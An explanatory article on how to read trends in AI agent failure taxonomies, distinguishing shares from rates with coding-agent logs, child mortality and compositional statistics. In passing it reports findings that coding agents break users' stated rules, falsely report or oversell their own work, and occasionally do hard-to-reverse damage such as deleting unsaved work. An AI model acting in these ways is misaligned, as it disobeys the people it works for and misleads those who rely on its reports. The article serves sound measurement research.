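# Reading trends in AI failure taxonomies: what a rising share of deceptive or rule-breaking failures shows

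## Shares, rates and what a failure taxonomy counts

A failure taxonomy lists and defines the ways a system goes wrong. Researchers who study AI agents use these taxonomies to sort the failures they find in records of real work. Faulty code and misread requests go into separate categories, and breaking a rule the user stated explicitly counts as a constraint violation. Researchers can then follow each category over time. They often plot its share, the fraction of all recorded failures that fall into that category.

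Shares are easy to misread because a type of failure can make up a larger share of all failures even as it becomes less frequent. For example, an agent might fail 150 times per 1,000 turns at first and 60 times per 1,000 a year later, where a turn is one user message and the agent's response. If constraint violations rise from 30% to 45% of its failures over that year, they still fall from 45 to 27 per 1,000 turns.

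The figures are made up, but Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found the same pattern in the logs of 20,574 sessions with coding agents. Failures per turn fell, while constraint violations and agents' false reports about their own work made up a growing share of the failures. Interpreting such a trend requires knowing how the percentages are calculated from the logs.

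### What an agent's log contains

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act as well as write. A coding agent can search files, edit them and run commands on a developer's machine. The model reads the user's request and calls a tool, the software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, and the model reads the result and makes its next call. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer. Developers use coding agents in a code editor (an integrated development environment, or IDE) or at a command line (a command-line interface, or CLI).

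The log of an agent's work can hold the user's messages, the agent's replies, the tool calls and their results. A session is a whole conversation, made up of turns. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample from one week of GitHub Copilot use in June 2026, with 13.5 million sessions, 95.1 million turns and about 775 million tool calls. The median session had three turns and 13 tool calls, and 87% of the calls to the model came from the agent's own loop, without a new message from the user.

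Logs differ in how much they record. The Copilot data show when each call happened, which tool it used and whether it succeeded, but the researchers did not collect the text of prompts, the code or the model's output. The data are enough to establish that tool calls failed in 9% of turns, but not whether the agent broke a rule, because the rule was in the user's prompt. A taxonomy with a category for constraint violations needs full transcripts, which are much scarcer. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered almost 18,000 transcripts from developers who had opted in to a tool that records their sessions and publishes them next to their code.

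### From log to trend

To plot a trend from transcripts, researchers select sessions, extract the failures, label them, count them and divide the counts by a denominator. Each of these five steps can change the result.

Selection matters because the missing sessions are rarely a random sample. In SWE-chat, a developer who abandons the agent's output entirely leaves no log, so some of the worst sessions never enter the data. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up a fifth of all sessions and each deserved a zero, the real average would be 58.6.

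The mix of sampled sessions can also change over time. Between the April and September 2026 releases of SWE-chat, the number of code repositories grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions from one agent, Claude Code, fell from 85% to 69%. The share of agent-written code that users saved to their projects rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. The agents may have improved, but the later release also includes different developers and tools, and the rise alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

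The next step is extraction, in which a person or, more often now, a language model reads each transcript and marks the episodes. An episode is one recorded instance of failure. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, define it as a fragment of evidence that describes a single fault, with its symptom and context, and they merge repeated descriptions of the same event. They drew 1,196 episodes from 467 bug reports and proposed fixes on GitHub. If they had counted each report or proposal as one failure, the total would have been 467.

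The number of failures also depends on how strict the reader is. In Tang and colleagues' study, a language model proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second pass discarded those the conversations did not support, leaving 16,118. In a test, the team cut the instructions for the second pass down to the core criterion, and it kept 74% of the proposed episodes instead of 56%, almost a third more failures from the same conversations. The fuller instructions were probably better, since 27 of 30 extra episodes that the team checked by hand were false alarms. Still, someone who sees only the final count cannot tell which instructions produced it.

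Labelling requires another kind of judgement. Li and colleagues give the example of a failed tool call. If the agent invented a wrong argument, the failure is the agent's. If the request was valid but an outside service was down, the agent isn't at fault. If the service returned something malformed and the agent neglected to check it, both contributed. The three cases may look much the same to the user, but they belong in different categories.

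A failed run can also carry several labels, so a percentage may be a share of runs or a share of labels. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, counts such a run once under each of its labels, which makes the published figures shares of labels. Suppose that 100 failed runs carry 130 labels between them, and that 39 of the runs involve a constraint violation. Constraint violations then occur in 39% of the failed runs but make up 30% of the labels.

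The opening question depends on the difference between a share and a rate. Both start from a count, the number of failures of some kind. A share is that count divided by the number of all failures. A rate is the count divided by a measure of use, such as turns or sessions. This measure is the exposure, meaning the amount of use during which a failure could have occurred.

*CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration tasks, reports tool-use errors as both a share and a rate. Agents made 627 of these errors in its trials, and the table below gives both figures.

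| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count | tool-use errors | 627 |
| Share | 627 out of 5,886 failed trials | 10.7% |
| Rate | 627 out of roughly 6,750 trials | 9.3% |

The two percentages are close only because the agents failed so often, in about 87% of trials. If an agent failed in 10% of trials, a category with the same 10.7% share of failures would have a rate of about 1.1%. Shares and rates are also easy to confuse. The text of *CHI-Bench* reports tool-use errors as 14.8% of failures in one of its three domains, but the 14.8% in the accompanying table is a percentage of all trials in that domain.

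A failure rate depends on the unit of exposure, so it means very little if the unit isn't given. A million failures in the Copilot sample would come to 74 per 1,000 sessions, 10.5 per 1,000 turns or 1.3 per 1,000 tool calls.

### Benchmark failures and failures in use

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which several later teams compare with their own taxonomies. A multi-agent system divides a task among several agents; one might plan a program, another write it and another test it. The researchers read more than 150 logs of such systems, which they call traces, without fixed categories. They noted what went wrong and grouped their notes into 14 failure modes under three headings. Specification issues include disobeying the task description and repeating completed steps. Inter-agent misalignment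 includes one agent withholding information that another needs. Task verification covers work that the system checks badly or not at all, and runs that end too early.

When three annotators first applied a draft of these categories to the same five traces, their agreement was 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team rewrote, split and merged definitions until agreement reached 0.88. They then had a language model apply the finished list, and its agreement with the human experts was 0.77. The collection has since grown to 1,642 traces.

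In the April 2025 version, specification issues made up 42% of the failures, inter-agent misalignment 37% and verification problems 21%. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of the failures and don't measure how often the systems fail.

The MAST traces come from benchmarks, which are sets of fixed tasks. A failure means the system did not achieve the task's objective. Researchers can control exposure by running later models on the same tasks. But the benchmarks don't involve real users, who might add a rule halfway through or lose patience.

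Real use has no answer key, so Tang and colleagues rely on the user's reaction and count a failure only when the log contains pushback, meaning a visible correction, rejection or complaint. They therefore don't count mistakes that a developer silently repairs. In real use, the tasks and the people who set them also change from month to month.

Li and colleagues show how much this matters for the categories themselves. They tried to match their own list of 65 failure types to MAST, and could match every MAST mode to at least one of their types. But 63% of their GitHub episodes fell into types with no counterpart in MAST, partly because MAST concentrates on how agents work together, while their list also covers outside services and infrastructure.

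Li and colleagues also compared failures described in the research literature with those on GitHub. Failures of external tools and services made up 2.8% of failures in the literature and 26.3% on GitHub, while planning failures made up 8.1% and 0.7%. Li and colleagues warn that these gaps reflect which failures are visible in each source and may not match how common the failures are in deployment. This seems right, because a broken connection produces an error message that someone can paste into a bug report, while a poor plan often doesn't.

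A taxonomy's categories also reflect the systems it came from. MAST is based on systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of MAST's modes (lost conversation history, conversation resets and repeated steps) do not arise when each agent keeps a separate context. Repeated steps made up 17% of the failures in the April 2025 version of MAST, more than any other mode. Without that mode, the shares of the others must rise, even if those failures occur as often as before.

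### Why the difference matters

Most categories in a failure taxonomy mainly interest the people who build or use the tool. Constraint violations and inaccurate self-reporting (an agent's false statement about the state of its own work, whatever the cause) draw wider attention because they look like disobedience and dishonesty. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is concerned with these traits. A rise in these categories' share of failures does not by itself show that alignment is getting worse, though readers may easily take it that way.

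Tang and colleagues do not go that far, and they report the falling overall rate alongside the rising shares. But they read the shift as an "alignment gap" and suggest that training may reward working code more than it rewards following a developer's rules or reporting honestly. They may be right, but that is a claim about the agents' behaviour, and the share of deceptive or rule-breaking failures depends just as much on how often other kinds of failure occur.

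Confusing shares with rates can also distort how common a behaviour seems. In Tang and colleagues' data, inaccurate self-reporting appears in 23% of failure episodes. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research group Transluce (2026), reports severe cases of a related behaviour, agents overselling their success, in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Transluce's figure covers only severe cases and does not require a complaint from the user. But the figures would differ even if both teams had used the same definition, because 23% is a share of failures and 1.8% is a rate per session.

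A problem can be large even when its rate is low. If 1.8% held for the 13.5 million Copilot sessions in Liu and colleagues' sample, there would be about 243,000 severe cases in a week. There is no particular reason to think it would hold, since SWE-chat draws on early adopters working in public, but the calculation shows why Transluce cares about behaviour that is absent from most sessions. Transluce also wants to monitor whether such misbehaviour is becoming more or less common in real use, which requires measuring its rate the same way each time.

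If agents break more rules per turn than they used to, some part of their training is getting worse, and developers have good reason to give them less freedom. If the share of rule-breaking has risen only because other failures have become rarer faster, the same chart mostly shows progress in coding, though rule-breaking is declining too slowly or not at all.

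## How a share can rise while the rate falls

Anyone who knows the total failure rate can turn a share back into a rate. Suppose a log covers E turns and contains N failures, and n of those failures are constraint violations. The violations have a rate of r = n/E, the total failure rate is R = N/E, and the violations' share is s = n/N. Dividing r by R cancels the number of turns, which leaves

s = r / R, or equivalently r = s × R.

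In the earlier example, the rate of violations fell 40%, from 45 per 1,000 turns (0.30 × 150) to 27 (0.45 × 60).

The same relationship holds for changes. If 0 marks the earlier period and 1 the later one, then

s₁/s₀ = (r₁/r₀) ÷ (R₁/R₀).

Violations fell to 0.6 of their old rate and all failures to 0.4 of theirs, so the violations' share grew by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. For small percentage changes, the growth of a category's share is approximately the growth of its rate minus the growth of the total rate. If violations fall by 2% a month and all failures by 5%, the violations' share grows by about 3% a month. The subtraction is exact for changes in logarithms, but it fails for large percentage changes. In the first example, subtracting −60% from −40% gives 20%, but the share grew by 50%.

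When total failures are falling, a rising share shows only that the category didn't fall as fast as the total. The category's rate may have fallen, stayed level or risen.

The share and the total rate have to count the same thing, so a share of labels has to be paired with total labels per turn, not failed runs per turn.

### The break-even point

The category's rate has risen only if its share grew by a larger factor than R₀/R₁, the old total failure rate divided by the new one. In the example that factor is 150/60 = 2.5, so violations would have to go from 30% to 75% of failures to be as frequent as before. The table repeats the example with three variations.

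| All failures per 1,000 turns | Share of violations | Violations per 1,000 turns | Change in the violations' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 → 60 | 30% → 45% | 45 → 27 | −40% |
| 150 → 60 | 30% → 75% | 45 → 45 | none |
| 150 → 60 | 30% → 80% | 45 → 48 | +7% |
| 150 → 120 | 30% → 45% | 45 → 54 | +20% |

The first and last rows would look identical on a chart of shares. But in the last row total failures fell by only a fifth, which puts the break-even point at 37.5%. The share rose above that, so the agent broke more rules per turn than before.

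Whether a category's rate could have risen also depends on its starting share. If total failures fall 2.5-fold, any category that began above 40% must have become rarer, because no share can exceed 100%. A rise in a small category's rate is easy to miss on a chart of shares. A category that grows from 2% to 6% of failures still takes up little of the chart, but its rate has risen by a fifth, from 3 to 3.6 per 1,000 turns. This is a good reason to check the rates of rare and serious failures separately.

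The same multiplication can reverse a comparison between two groups. In Tang and colleagues' data, constraint violations appear in 49% of the failure episodes from command-line sessions and 32% of those from code editors. But the command-line sessions had 51 failure episodes per 1,000 turns, while the editor sessions had 132. The command-line sessions therefore had roughly 25 violations per 1,000 turns and the editor sessions 43, so the group with the higher share has the lower rate. People tend to delegate broader tasks at the command line, and a turn there may involve more work, so the comparison per turn isn't conclusive. Tang and colleagues fitted their trends over time to shares and don't report trends in the rate of each category.

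### Newborn deaths

Child mortality follows the same pattern, and here the rates are available as well as the shares. The share of under-five deaths that occurred in the first 28 days of life rose from 40% in 1990 to 47% in 2024, according to UNICEF's *The neonatal period is the most vulnerable time for a child*. Over the same period, the death rate in those first 28 days fell by 53%, from 36.6 to 17.2 per 1,000 live births.

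UNICEF's *Child survival* puts under-five mortality at 93.5 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1990 and 37.4 in 2024, the same 2.5-fold fall as in the made-up example. Newborn mortality could have stayed level only if newborns' share of these deaths had risen from 40% to about 100%, with hardly any child dying between the first month and the fifth birthday.

Newborns' share of under-five deaths rose because the death rate fell faster among older children. Subtracting the newborn rate from the total shows that deaths between one month and five years fell from 56.9 to 20.2 per 1,000 live births, or by 64%. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) reports that since 2000, the death rate among children aged 1 to 59 months has fallen by 75% for diarrhoea and 63% for pneumonia, while the newborn death rate from prematurity has fallen by only 30%.

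The growth-rate version of the identity also applies here. Newborn mortality fell by an average of 2.2% a year, while the under-five figures imply that the total fell by about 2.7% a year. Over 34 years, that difference of half a percentage point a year would raise the newborn share by about a sixth, which is close to the published change.

Ranking regions by share can be misleading. Newborns account for 38% of under-five deaths in sub-Saharan Africa and 63% in South Asia, but newborn mortality is higher in sub-Saharan Africa, at 26.6 per 1,000 live births against 21.1. The newborn share is lower there because so many older children under five die as well. Someone who looked only at the shares would send help for newborns to South Asia first, even though the rate is higher in sub-Saharan Africa.

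The rising global share is still a sign that progress for newborns has lagged, and a health ministry might reasonably respond by spending more on care around birth. But it would be a mistake to conclude that being born had become more dangerous.

### When only the deaths are known

Epidemiologists have argued over how much a share can show, because sometimes shares are the only figures they have. In the United States, death certificates record the cause of death and the person's usual occupation, but not how many living people do the same job. A researcher who has only the certificates therefore can't calculate a death rate for an occupation.

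The usual substitute is the proportionate mortality ratio, or PMR. CDC's *National Occupational Mortality Surveillance (NOMS)* describes an American programme that tracks causes of death by occupation. It defines the PMR as the share of a group's deaths due to one cause, divided by that cause's share of deaths among all workers, times 100. If cancer caused 30% of deaths among roofers and 20% among all workers, roofers would have a PMR of 150 for cancer.

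When researchers do know the population, they can calculate a standardized mortality ratio (SMR). They divide the group's actual deaths by the number expected at the general population's death rates, allowing for age, and again multiply by 100. The PMR is related to the SMR as a share is to a rate. Leaving age aside, the PMR for a cause is the SMR for that cause as a percentage of the SMR for all causes together, as Breslow and Day explain in *Rates and Rate Standardization*, a textbook chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer.

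In one example, 172 men in a group of foundry workers had died. Their standardized mortality ratio (SMR) for all causes was 55, so they died at little more than half the general rate. For cancer, their SMR was 88 and their proportional mortality ratio (PMR) was 153. They were less likely than other people to die of cancer, but cancer made up a much larger share of their deaths because their death rate from other causes was even lower.

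The foundry may still have harmed its workers. People in industrial jobs tend to be healthier than the general population, and if that advantage applied equally to every disease, a high share of cancer deaths would point to something in the workplace that causes cancer. Breslow and Day think the workers' high share of respiratory cancers is more plausibly explained by a smaller health advantage for cancer than for other diseases. The high share is consistent with both explanations, and the cause of a rising share of constraint violations is uncertain in the same way.

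Roman, Beral and colleagues conclude in *A comparison of standardized and proportional mortality ratios* that a proportional mortality ratio (PMR) can be a useful indicator if people interpret it cautiously. They compared PMRs with standardized mortality ratios (SMRs) in 30 randomly selected British occupational groups. A PMR above 100 almost always meant that the group's SMR for that cause was higher than its SMR for all causes. Among conditions with significantly high PMRs above 200, about 70% also had significantly high SMRs.

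That seems fair for a first search through hundreds of jobs and diseases, where a false lead does little harm. But their main result restates the identity. A PMR above 100 means that the group does worse on that cause than it does on average, and its average may be very good. In about 30% of the cases where a cause's share of deaths was at least twice the normal share, the death rate from that cause was not significantly above normal.

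Miettinen and Wang (1981), in *An alternative to the proportionate mortality ratio*, objected that a PMR depends on the size of the group of "other causes". They proposed using odds to compare deaths from the cause of interest with deaths from selected other causes. In the coding example, the odds of a constraint violation against any other failure rose from 30:70 to 45:55, an increase of 1.9 times. If the rate of other failures had stayed constant, violations would have become 1.9 times as frequent. But other failures fell from 105 to 33 per 1,000 turns, and violations fell from 45 to 27. The method works only if the comparison category has a stable rate, and the shares alone can't show which category does.

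Researchers still use data on deaths alone. *Alzheimer's disease mortality among taxi and ambulance drivers* (Patel et al., 2024) covered almost nine million American deaths across 443 occupations. Alzheimer's disease was a cause of 3.88% of all the deaths but only 1.03% of taxi drivers' deaths. After adjustment for age at death and other differences, taxi and ambulance drivers had the lowest percentages of any occupation. The finding attracted attention because both jobs involve constant navigation, which relies on a part of the brain that Alzheimer's affects early.

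The drivers had died at about 64 to 67 on average, and people in other occupations at 74. Alzheimer's typically begins after 65, so some drivers may have died of something else before it could appear. The statistical adjustment helps, but the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones still considered the age gap a serious limitation of the study in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study reporting lower Alzheimer's deaths in certain professions*.

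People who study AI agents can usually calculate the failure rate, because an agent's log normally shows how many turns and sessions took place. The exceptions are collections of failures without a record of ordinary use, such as the bug reports and proposed fixes that Li and colleagues gathered from GitHub. Shares may be the best that anyone can get from such a collection.

### Choosing the right figure

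Shares are the best figure for some jobs, and a rate isn't always what people need. Different questions call for different figures.

| Question | Figure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| How many times did people have to deal with this failure? | Count | number of failures |
| How often does it happen? | Rate | count ÷ exposure |
| A run has failed; what probably went wrong? | Share | count ÷ all failures |
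| How much harm does it do for a given amount of use? | Severity-weighted rate | sum of severity scores ÷ exposure |

In the third situation, a developer's agent has just failed, so the overall failure rate no longer matters. In Tang and colleagues' data, 38% of episodes involve a constraint violation and 3% a malformed command or tool call. Other things being equal, it makes sense to reread the instructions before checking the command syntax.

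Shares also help a team decide what to fix next, because they show the most each fix could achieve. In that dataset, halving the constraint violations would remove at most 19% of the episodes, and eliminating malformed commands would remove at most 3%. The reductions could be smaller because some episodes carry a second label and would remain as failures of another kind. The team would still have to consider how hard each fix is and how much harm each failure does.

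Public health agencies use shares in a similar way. CDC's *About PMR Charts for Cancer & Chronic Disease* presents proportionate mortality ratios (PMRs) by industry to help advisory councils see where to focus further studies and prevention. The textbook *Gordis Epidemiology* recommends using each cause's share of deaths to identify the major causes quickly, but warns that this share can't measure anyone's risk of dying from that cause.

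Counts have the opposite weakness, since they grow with use. *Gordis Epidemiology* gives the example of cancer deaths in the United States, which rose between 1999 and 2019. The rise alone doesn't show that the risk of dying from cancer went up, because the population could have grown just as fast. But the count is the right number for planning hospital beds, because hospitals have to treat every patient. Suppose the agent in the example handled 10,000 turns in the first period and 40,000 in the second. Users would have met 450 constraint violations in the first period and 1,080 in the second, so a support team would have more work even though the rate fell by 40%.

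Counts, rates and shares all give a minor annoyance the same weight as a deleted database. Epidemiologists avoid the equivalent problem with deaths by measuring years of potential life lost. They subtract each person's age at death from a standard age, usually 75 in American figures, and add up the results. A death at 1 counts for 74 years and a death at 50 for 25. In the United States in 2020, suicide ranked seventh among causes by number of deaths but fourth by years lost, because many of the people who died were young.

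Harm from coding agents has no equally natural unit. Tang and colleagues sorted their episodes by severity and found that in 90.5% of them, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, for example by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work.

A severity-weighted rate depends on the weights chosen for these groups. Suppose an episode whose only harm is lost effort or trust counts as 1, an easily reversed one as 5 and a hard-to-reverse one as 100. The 11 hard-to-reverse episodes then make up 5% of the weighted total. If each of them counts as 1,000, they make up 34%. Either choice is defensible, so anyone who publishes a severity-weighted rate should also publish the weights and the unweighted counts. The severity labels are also unreliable. The language model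 that assigned them matched the researchers' agreed answer in only 64% of a test sample, and the two researchers had agreed with each other in 71%.

### What to report

Medical researchers have already settled how to report changes in how often something happens. In *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), Hopewell, Chan and colleagues list what a report of a randomised trial should contain. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, they ask for the number of people analysed, the result in each group, and the estimated effect in both absolute and relative terms, with its precision.

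Relative and absolute changes can leave very different impressions. If an agent's hard-to-reverse failures rose from 1 to 2 per 100,000 turns, the relative change would be a doubling and the absolute change would be one extra failure per 100,000 turns. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the same guidelines, recommends giving both because relative figures alone can exaggerate an effect when the outcome is rare. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews that found only 8% to 20% of trial reports follow this advice.

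In the example, constraint violations fell by 40%, or 18 per 1,000 turns. Total failures fell by 90 per 1,000 turns, so violations contributed a fifth of the improvement, although they had made up 30% of the failures at the start. This comparison is a more informative way to describe the lag than the rise in their share.

A study of agent failures could report all of this in a few lines per category. Here is the example again, with the exposures of 10,000 and 40,000 turns.

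| Constraint violations | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 450 | 1,080 |
| Exposure | 10,000 turns | 40,000 turns |
| Rate per 1,000 turns (95% interval) | 45 (40.9 to 49.4) | 27 (25.4 to 28.7) |
| Share of all failures | 30% (of 1,500) | 45% (of 2,400) |

The count and the share rise while the rate falls, and all three figures are correct. The table should include the total number of failures so that readers can calculate the total failure rate and apply the break-even rule themselves.

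The interval shows how far the rate could be off by chance alone. It is narrow here because the counts are large. For a count of 15, the exact 95% limits in Breslow and Day's chapter run from 0.56 to 1.65 times the estimate, and the range is wider still for the 11 hard-to-reverse episodes. A rare category can easily double from one quarter to the next without any change in the agent.

The intervals in the table also assume that failures occur independently, which they don't in real logs. Tang and colleagues found that 52% of sessions contained a failure when the previous session in the same code repository had one, compared with 34% otherwise. Failures cluster in particular projects, so a few difficult projects can shift the overall rate. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole repositories instead of single turns, which usually widens the interval.

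## What statistics on shares can and cannot recover

Some published failure trends give only shares. Statisticians call a set of shares of one whole a composition, and they have worked on such data for more than a century, mostly with rocks, household budgets and bacteria. Their methods can show which categories grew relative to which others, but they cannot recover the failure rates from the shares alone. Dividing every count by the total, a step called closure, discards the total, which cannot be calculated from the shares.

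### Correlations created by division

In 1897 the statistician Karl Pearson pointed out that dividing unrelated numbers by a common figure makes them look related. If three numbers x, y and z vary independently, x and y are uncorrelated, but x/z and y/z are correlated because a large z makes both fractions small and a small z makes both large. If all three numbers vary by the same modest percentage around their averages, the correlation between the fractions is about 0.5.

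Closure, the constraint that shares add up to 1, has a stronger effect because the divisor is the sum of the counts being divided. When one share falls, at least one other must rise. A share's variance and its covariances with all the other shares add up to zero, so if the share varies, at least one of those covariances is negative. If three categories are equally common and equally variable, with unrelated counts, the correlation between any two of their shares is −0.5. With seven categories it is −0.17.

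A chart on which faulty code shrinks while constraint violations grow is therefore weak evidence of any connection between them.

A similar effect can arise within sessions. Tang and colleagues found that constraint violations and faulty code appeared together in sessions only 0.71 times as often as chance would predict, and they suggest that following rules and writing correct code are distinct aspects of an agent's behaviour. They may be, but a ratio below 1 can also come from leaving out the sessions without failures. Suppose two kinds of failure are independent and each occurs in 20% of sessions. Both then occur in 4% of sessions, as chance predicts. But among the 36% of sessions with at least one of them, each occurs in 56% and both occur in 11%, which is only 0.36 times the 31% that chance would predict.

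If two kinds of failure occur independently, the ratio calculated from failed sessions only equals the fraction of all sessions that failed. In Tang and colleagues' data, that fraction is between about 34% and 52%. If they calculated the ratio of 0.71 from failed sessions only, violations and faulty code appear together more often than independent failures would. If they used all sessions, the two appear together less often.

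### Log-ratios

The statistician John Aitchison's remedy, proposed in the 1980s, was to compare the categories with each other instead of with the total. As Greenacre and Erb explain in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data* (2026), Aitchison mostly had incomplete lists in mind, such as a rock sample in which a geologist has measured five components out of many. Measuring a sixth changes all five shares but not the ratios among them. Similarly, dropping the repeated-steps mode from MAST would raise every other mode's share without changing the ratios between them.

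Aitchison also took the logarithm of each ratio, so that a doubling and a halving become equal and opposite changes. Two versions are common. The additive log-ratio compares each share with the share of one chosen reference category:

alr(i) = ln(sᵢ / s_ref).

The centred log-ratio compares it with the geometric mean of all k shares:

clr(i) = ln(sᵢ / g), where g = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_k)^(1/k).

This example uses the made-up agent from earlier, with its other failures split into faulty code and misread requests. The additive log-ratios below use faulty code as the reference.

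| Category | Failures per 1,000 turns | Share | Additive log-ratio | Centred log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violations | 45 → 27 | 30% → 45% | −0.51 → 0.41 | −0.04 → 0.33 |
| Faulty code | 75 → 18 | 50% → 30% | 0 → 0 | 0.48 → −0.07 |
| Misread requests | 30 → 15 | 20% → 25% | −0.92 → −0.18 | −0.44 → −0.26 |

The additive log-ratio of constraint violations to faulty code rises from ln(0.30/0.50) = −0.51 to ln(0.45/0.30) = 0.41 a year later. This change of 0.92 means that the ratio of violations to faulty code grew by a factor of 2.5. The centred log-ratio compares violations with the geometric mean of the shares, which is 0.311 at first and 0.323 later. It rises by 0.37, so violations grew by 44% relative to that mean.

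Both statements are correct, but neither shows that violations became 40% less frequent. Log-ratios solve the problem of incomplete lists and describe relative change better than raw shares do, but measuring a change in frequency still requires a rate.

### Why the level is lost

A short proof shows that the limit applies to every method. Suppose the agent works for E turns and the failures in each category arrive independently at a constant rate λᵢ per turn. The count nᵢ then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean λᵢE. The probability of a particular set of counts is the product of the Poisson probabilities:

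E^N × λ₁^n₁ × … × λ_k^n_k × e^(−ΛE) ÷ (n₁! × … × n_k!),

where N is the total count and Λ is the sum of the rates. The total is also a Poisson variable, with mean ΛE, so its probability is (ΛE)^N × e^(−ΛE) ÷ N!. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the probability of the counts once the total is known:

N! ÷ (n₁! × … × n_k!) × (λ₁/Λ)^n₁ × … × (λ_k/Λ)^n_k.

This is a multinomial distribution, as *Review of Probability Distributions for Modeling Count Data* (2020) also shows. The exposure E cancels, and the rates appear only as fractions of their sum. Doubling every rate doesn't change these fractions, so it doesn't change the probability of any observed set of shares.

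In the example, the second year's shares came from rates of 27, 18 and 15 per 1,000 turns. Rates of 67.5, 45 and 37.5 would produce the same shares with the same probability, but violations would then have become 50% more frequent since the first year. The shares alone cannot distinguish these two histories. The total number of failures helps only if the number of turns is also known. A total of 2,400 failures could mean 60 per 1,000 turns over 40,000 turns or 240 per 1,000 over 10,000.

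Collecting more failures doesn't help. *Scale Reliant Inference* (Nixon and Letourneau, 2022) shows that when a dataset's totals are arbitrary, the problem gets worse as the data grow. The answer depends on an assumed total, and if that assumption is wrong, more data narrow the error bars around a wrong answer. Many standard corrections contain such an assumption. According to *Sparse Bayesian Partially Identified Models for Sequence Count Data* (2025), rescaling every sample to a common total amounts to fixing the unknown scale at a single value.

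Both works recommend including the uncertainty about the scale in the analysis. For a failure log, suppose we know only that total failures per turn fell by somewhere between 20% and 60%. The violations' share grew by a factor of 1.5, so their rate changed by a factor between 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 and 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The rate could therefore have fallen by as much as 40% or risen by as much as 20%.

The same cancellation is one advantage of shares, because they don't change when something multiplies every category by the same factor. If a lenient reader catches only 70% of the failures in every category, the measured rates are too low but the shares are right. A month of unusually hard projects that raises every category by the same factor also leaves the shares unchanged. But a reader who misses faulty code more often than broken rules will distort the shares.

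### Adding the missing part

Exposure is easy to include in a composition. Greenacre and Erb suggest adding the missing size as one more category, which they call a filler part. For an agent that makes at most one failure per turn, the filler is the turns without a failure. In the example, there were 850 of these per 1,000 turns at first and 940 a year later. With the filler included, each failure category's share is its rate per turn, and constraint violations fall from 4.5% of turns to 2.7%.

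Their data on the diets of Arctic charr, a fish, show how much the filler can matter. One fish's stomach was 10% full, and insect larvae made up a fifth of the contents. Another's was full, and larvae made up a tenth. The second fish had half the share of larvae but five times the amount, because larvae filled 10% of its stomach and only 2% of the first fish's. The marine biologist wanted to know which prey the fish chose, so shares suited the study, but they would not show how many larvae the fish remove from a lake.

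Greenacre and Erb also argue that log-ratios are optional when a list of categories is complete. Their main example is a survey of how 980 people in the UK spent a day. An extra hour of work means an hour less of something else, so the strong negative correlation between work and leisure, −0.59, describes a real trade-off. A failure taxonomy with an "other" category is complete in that every failure fits somewhere. But an agent's total number of failures isn't fixed, unlike the number of hours in a day, so the argument for reading negative correlations as trade-offs doesn't apply.

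### Choosing a reference category

Without exposure data, the remaining option is to compare the category of interest with one that has a stable rate, as Miettinen and Wang proposed for death certificates. The result depends heavily on which comparison category the analyst picks, as the example shows.

| Compared with | Change in constraint violations | Change in misread requests |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | × 2.5 | × 2.1 |
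| Misread requests | × 1.2 | — |
| Constraint violations | — | × 0.83 |
| Turns | × 0.6 | × 0.5 |

Misread requests appear to double relative to faulty code but to decline relative to constraint violations. An analyst who assumed that the rate of faulty code was stable would report that misread requests and constraint violations had both surged, though both had become rarer. Faulty code is a poor reference for coding agents because it is the failure that developers have worked hardest to reduce.

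Shares can establish the order of the changes, because it is the same whichever reference we use. Violations fell the least, misread requests came next and faulty code fell the most.

### What microbiologists did about it

Researchers who study bacteria in the human gut or mouth ran into the same problem. They sequence the DNA in a sample and count the fragments from each type of bacterium. The total depends on the machine and the preparation, so it doesn't measure how many bacteria were in the sample.

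In *Establishing microbial composition measurement standards with reference frames*, Morton, Marotz and colleagues (2019) describe two types of bacteria that are equally common before a treatment. Afterward, the first is twice as common as the second. The first might have quadrupled while the second doubled, or the first might have halved while the second fell to a quarter of its original number. They call the ratio's denominator a "reference frame", a term borrowed from physics, where a speed means little until someone specifies what it is relative to.

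They then tested the idea on saliva from before and after people brushed their teeth. Each person gave saliva for exactly five minutes, and the team counted the cells as well as sequencing the DNA. Brushing greatly reduced the total number of bacteria. The share of *Actinomyces* rose significantly (p = 0.002), but the cell counts showed no increase in it. Its share rose because brushing removed more of the other bacteria. *Actinomyces* anchors itself to the tooth, while *Haemophilus* sits near the outside of the bacterial film, where a brush reaches it more easily.

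When Morton and colleagues tested every type of bacterium for a change, the results from shares agreed poorly with those from cell counts, with a rank correlation of only 0.09 between the p-values. When they first divided the amount of each type by the amount of *Actinomyces*, the two sets of results were identical, because the unknown total cancels in a ratio. The ratios correctly showed that *Haemophilus* had declined relative to *Actinomyces*, but only the cell counts could show that it had declined in number.

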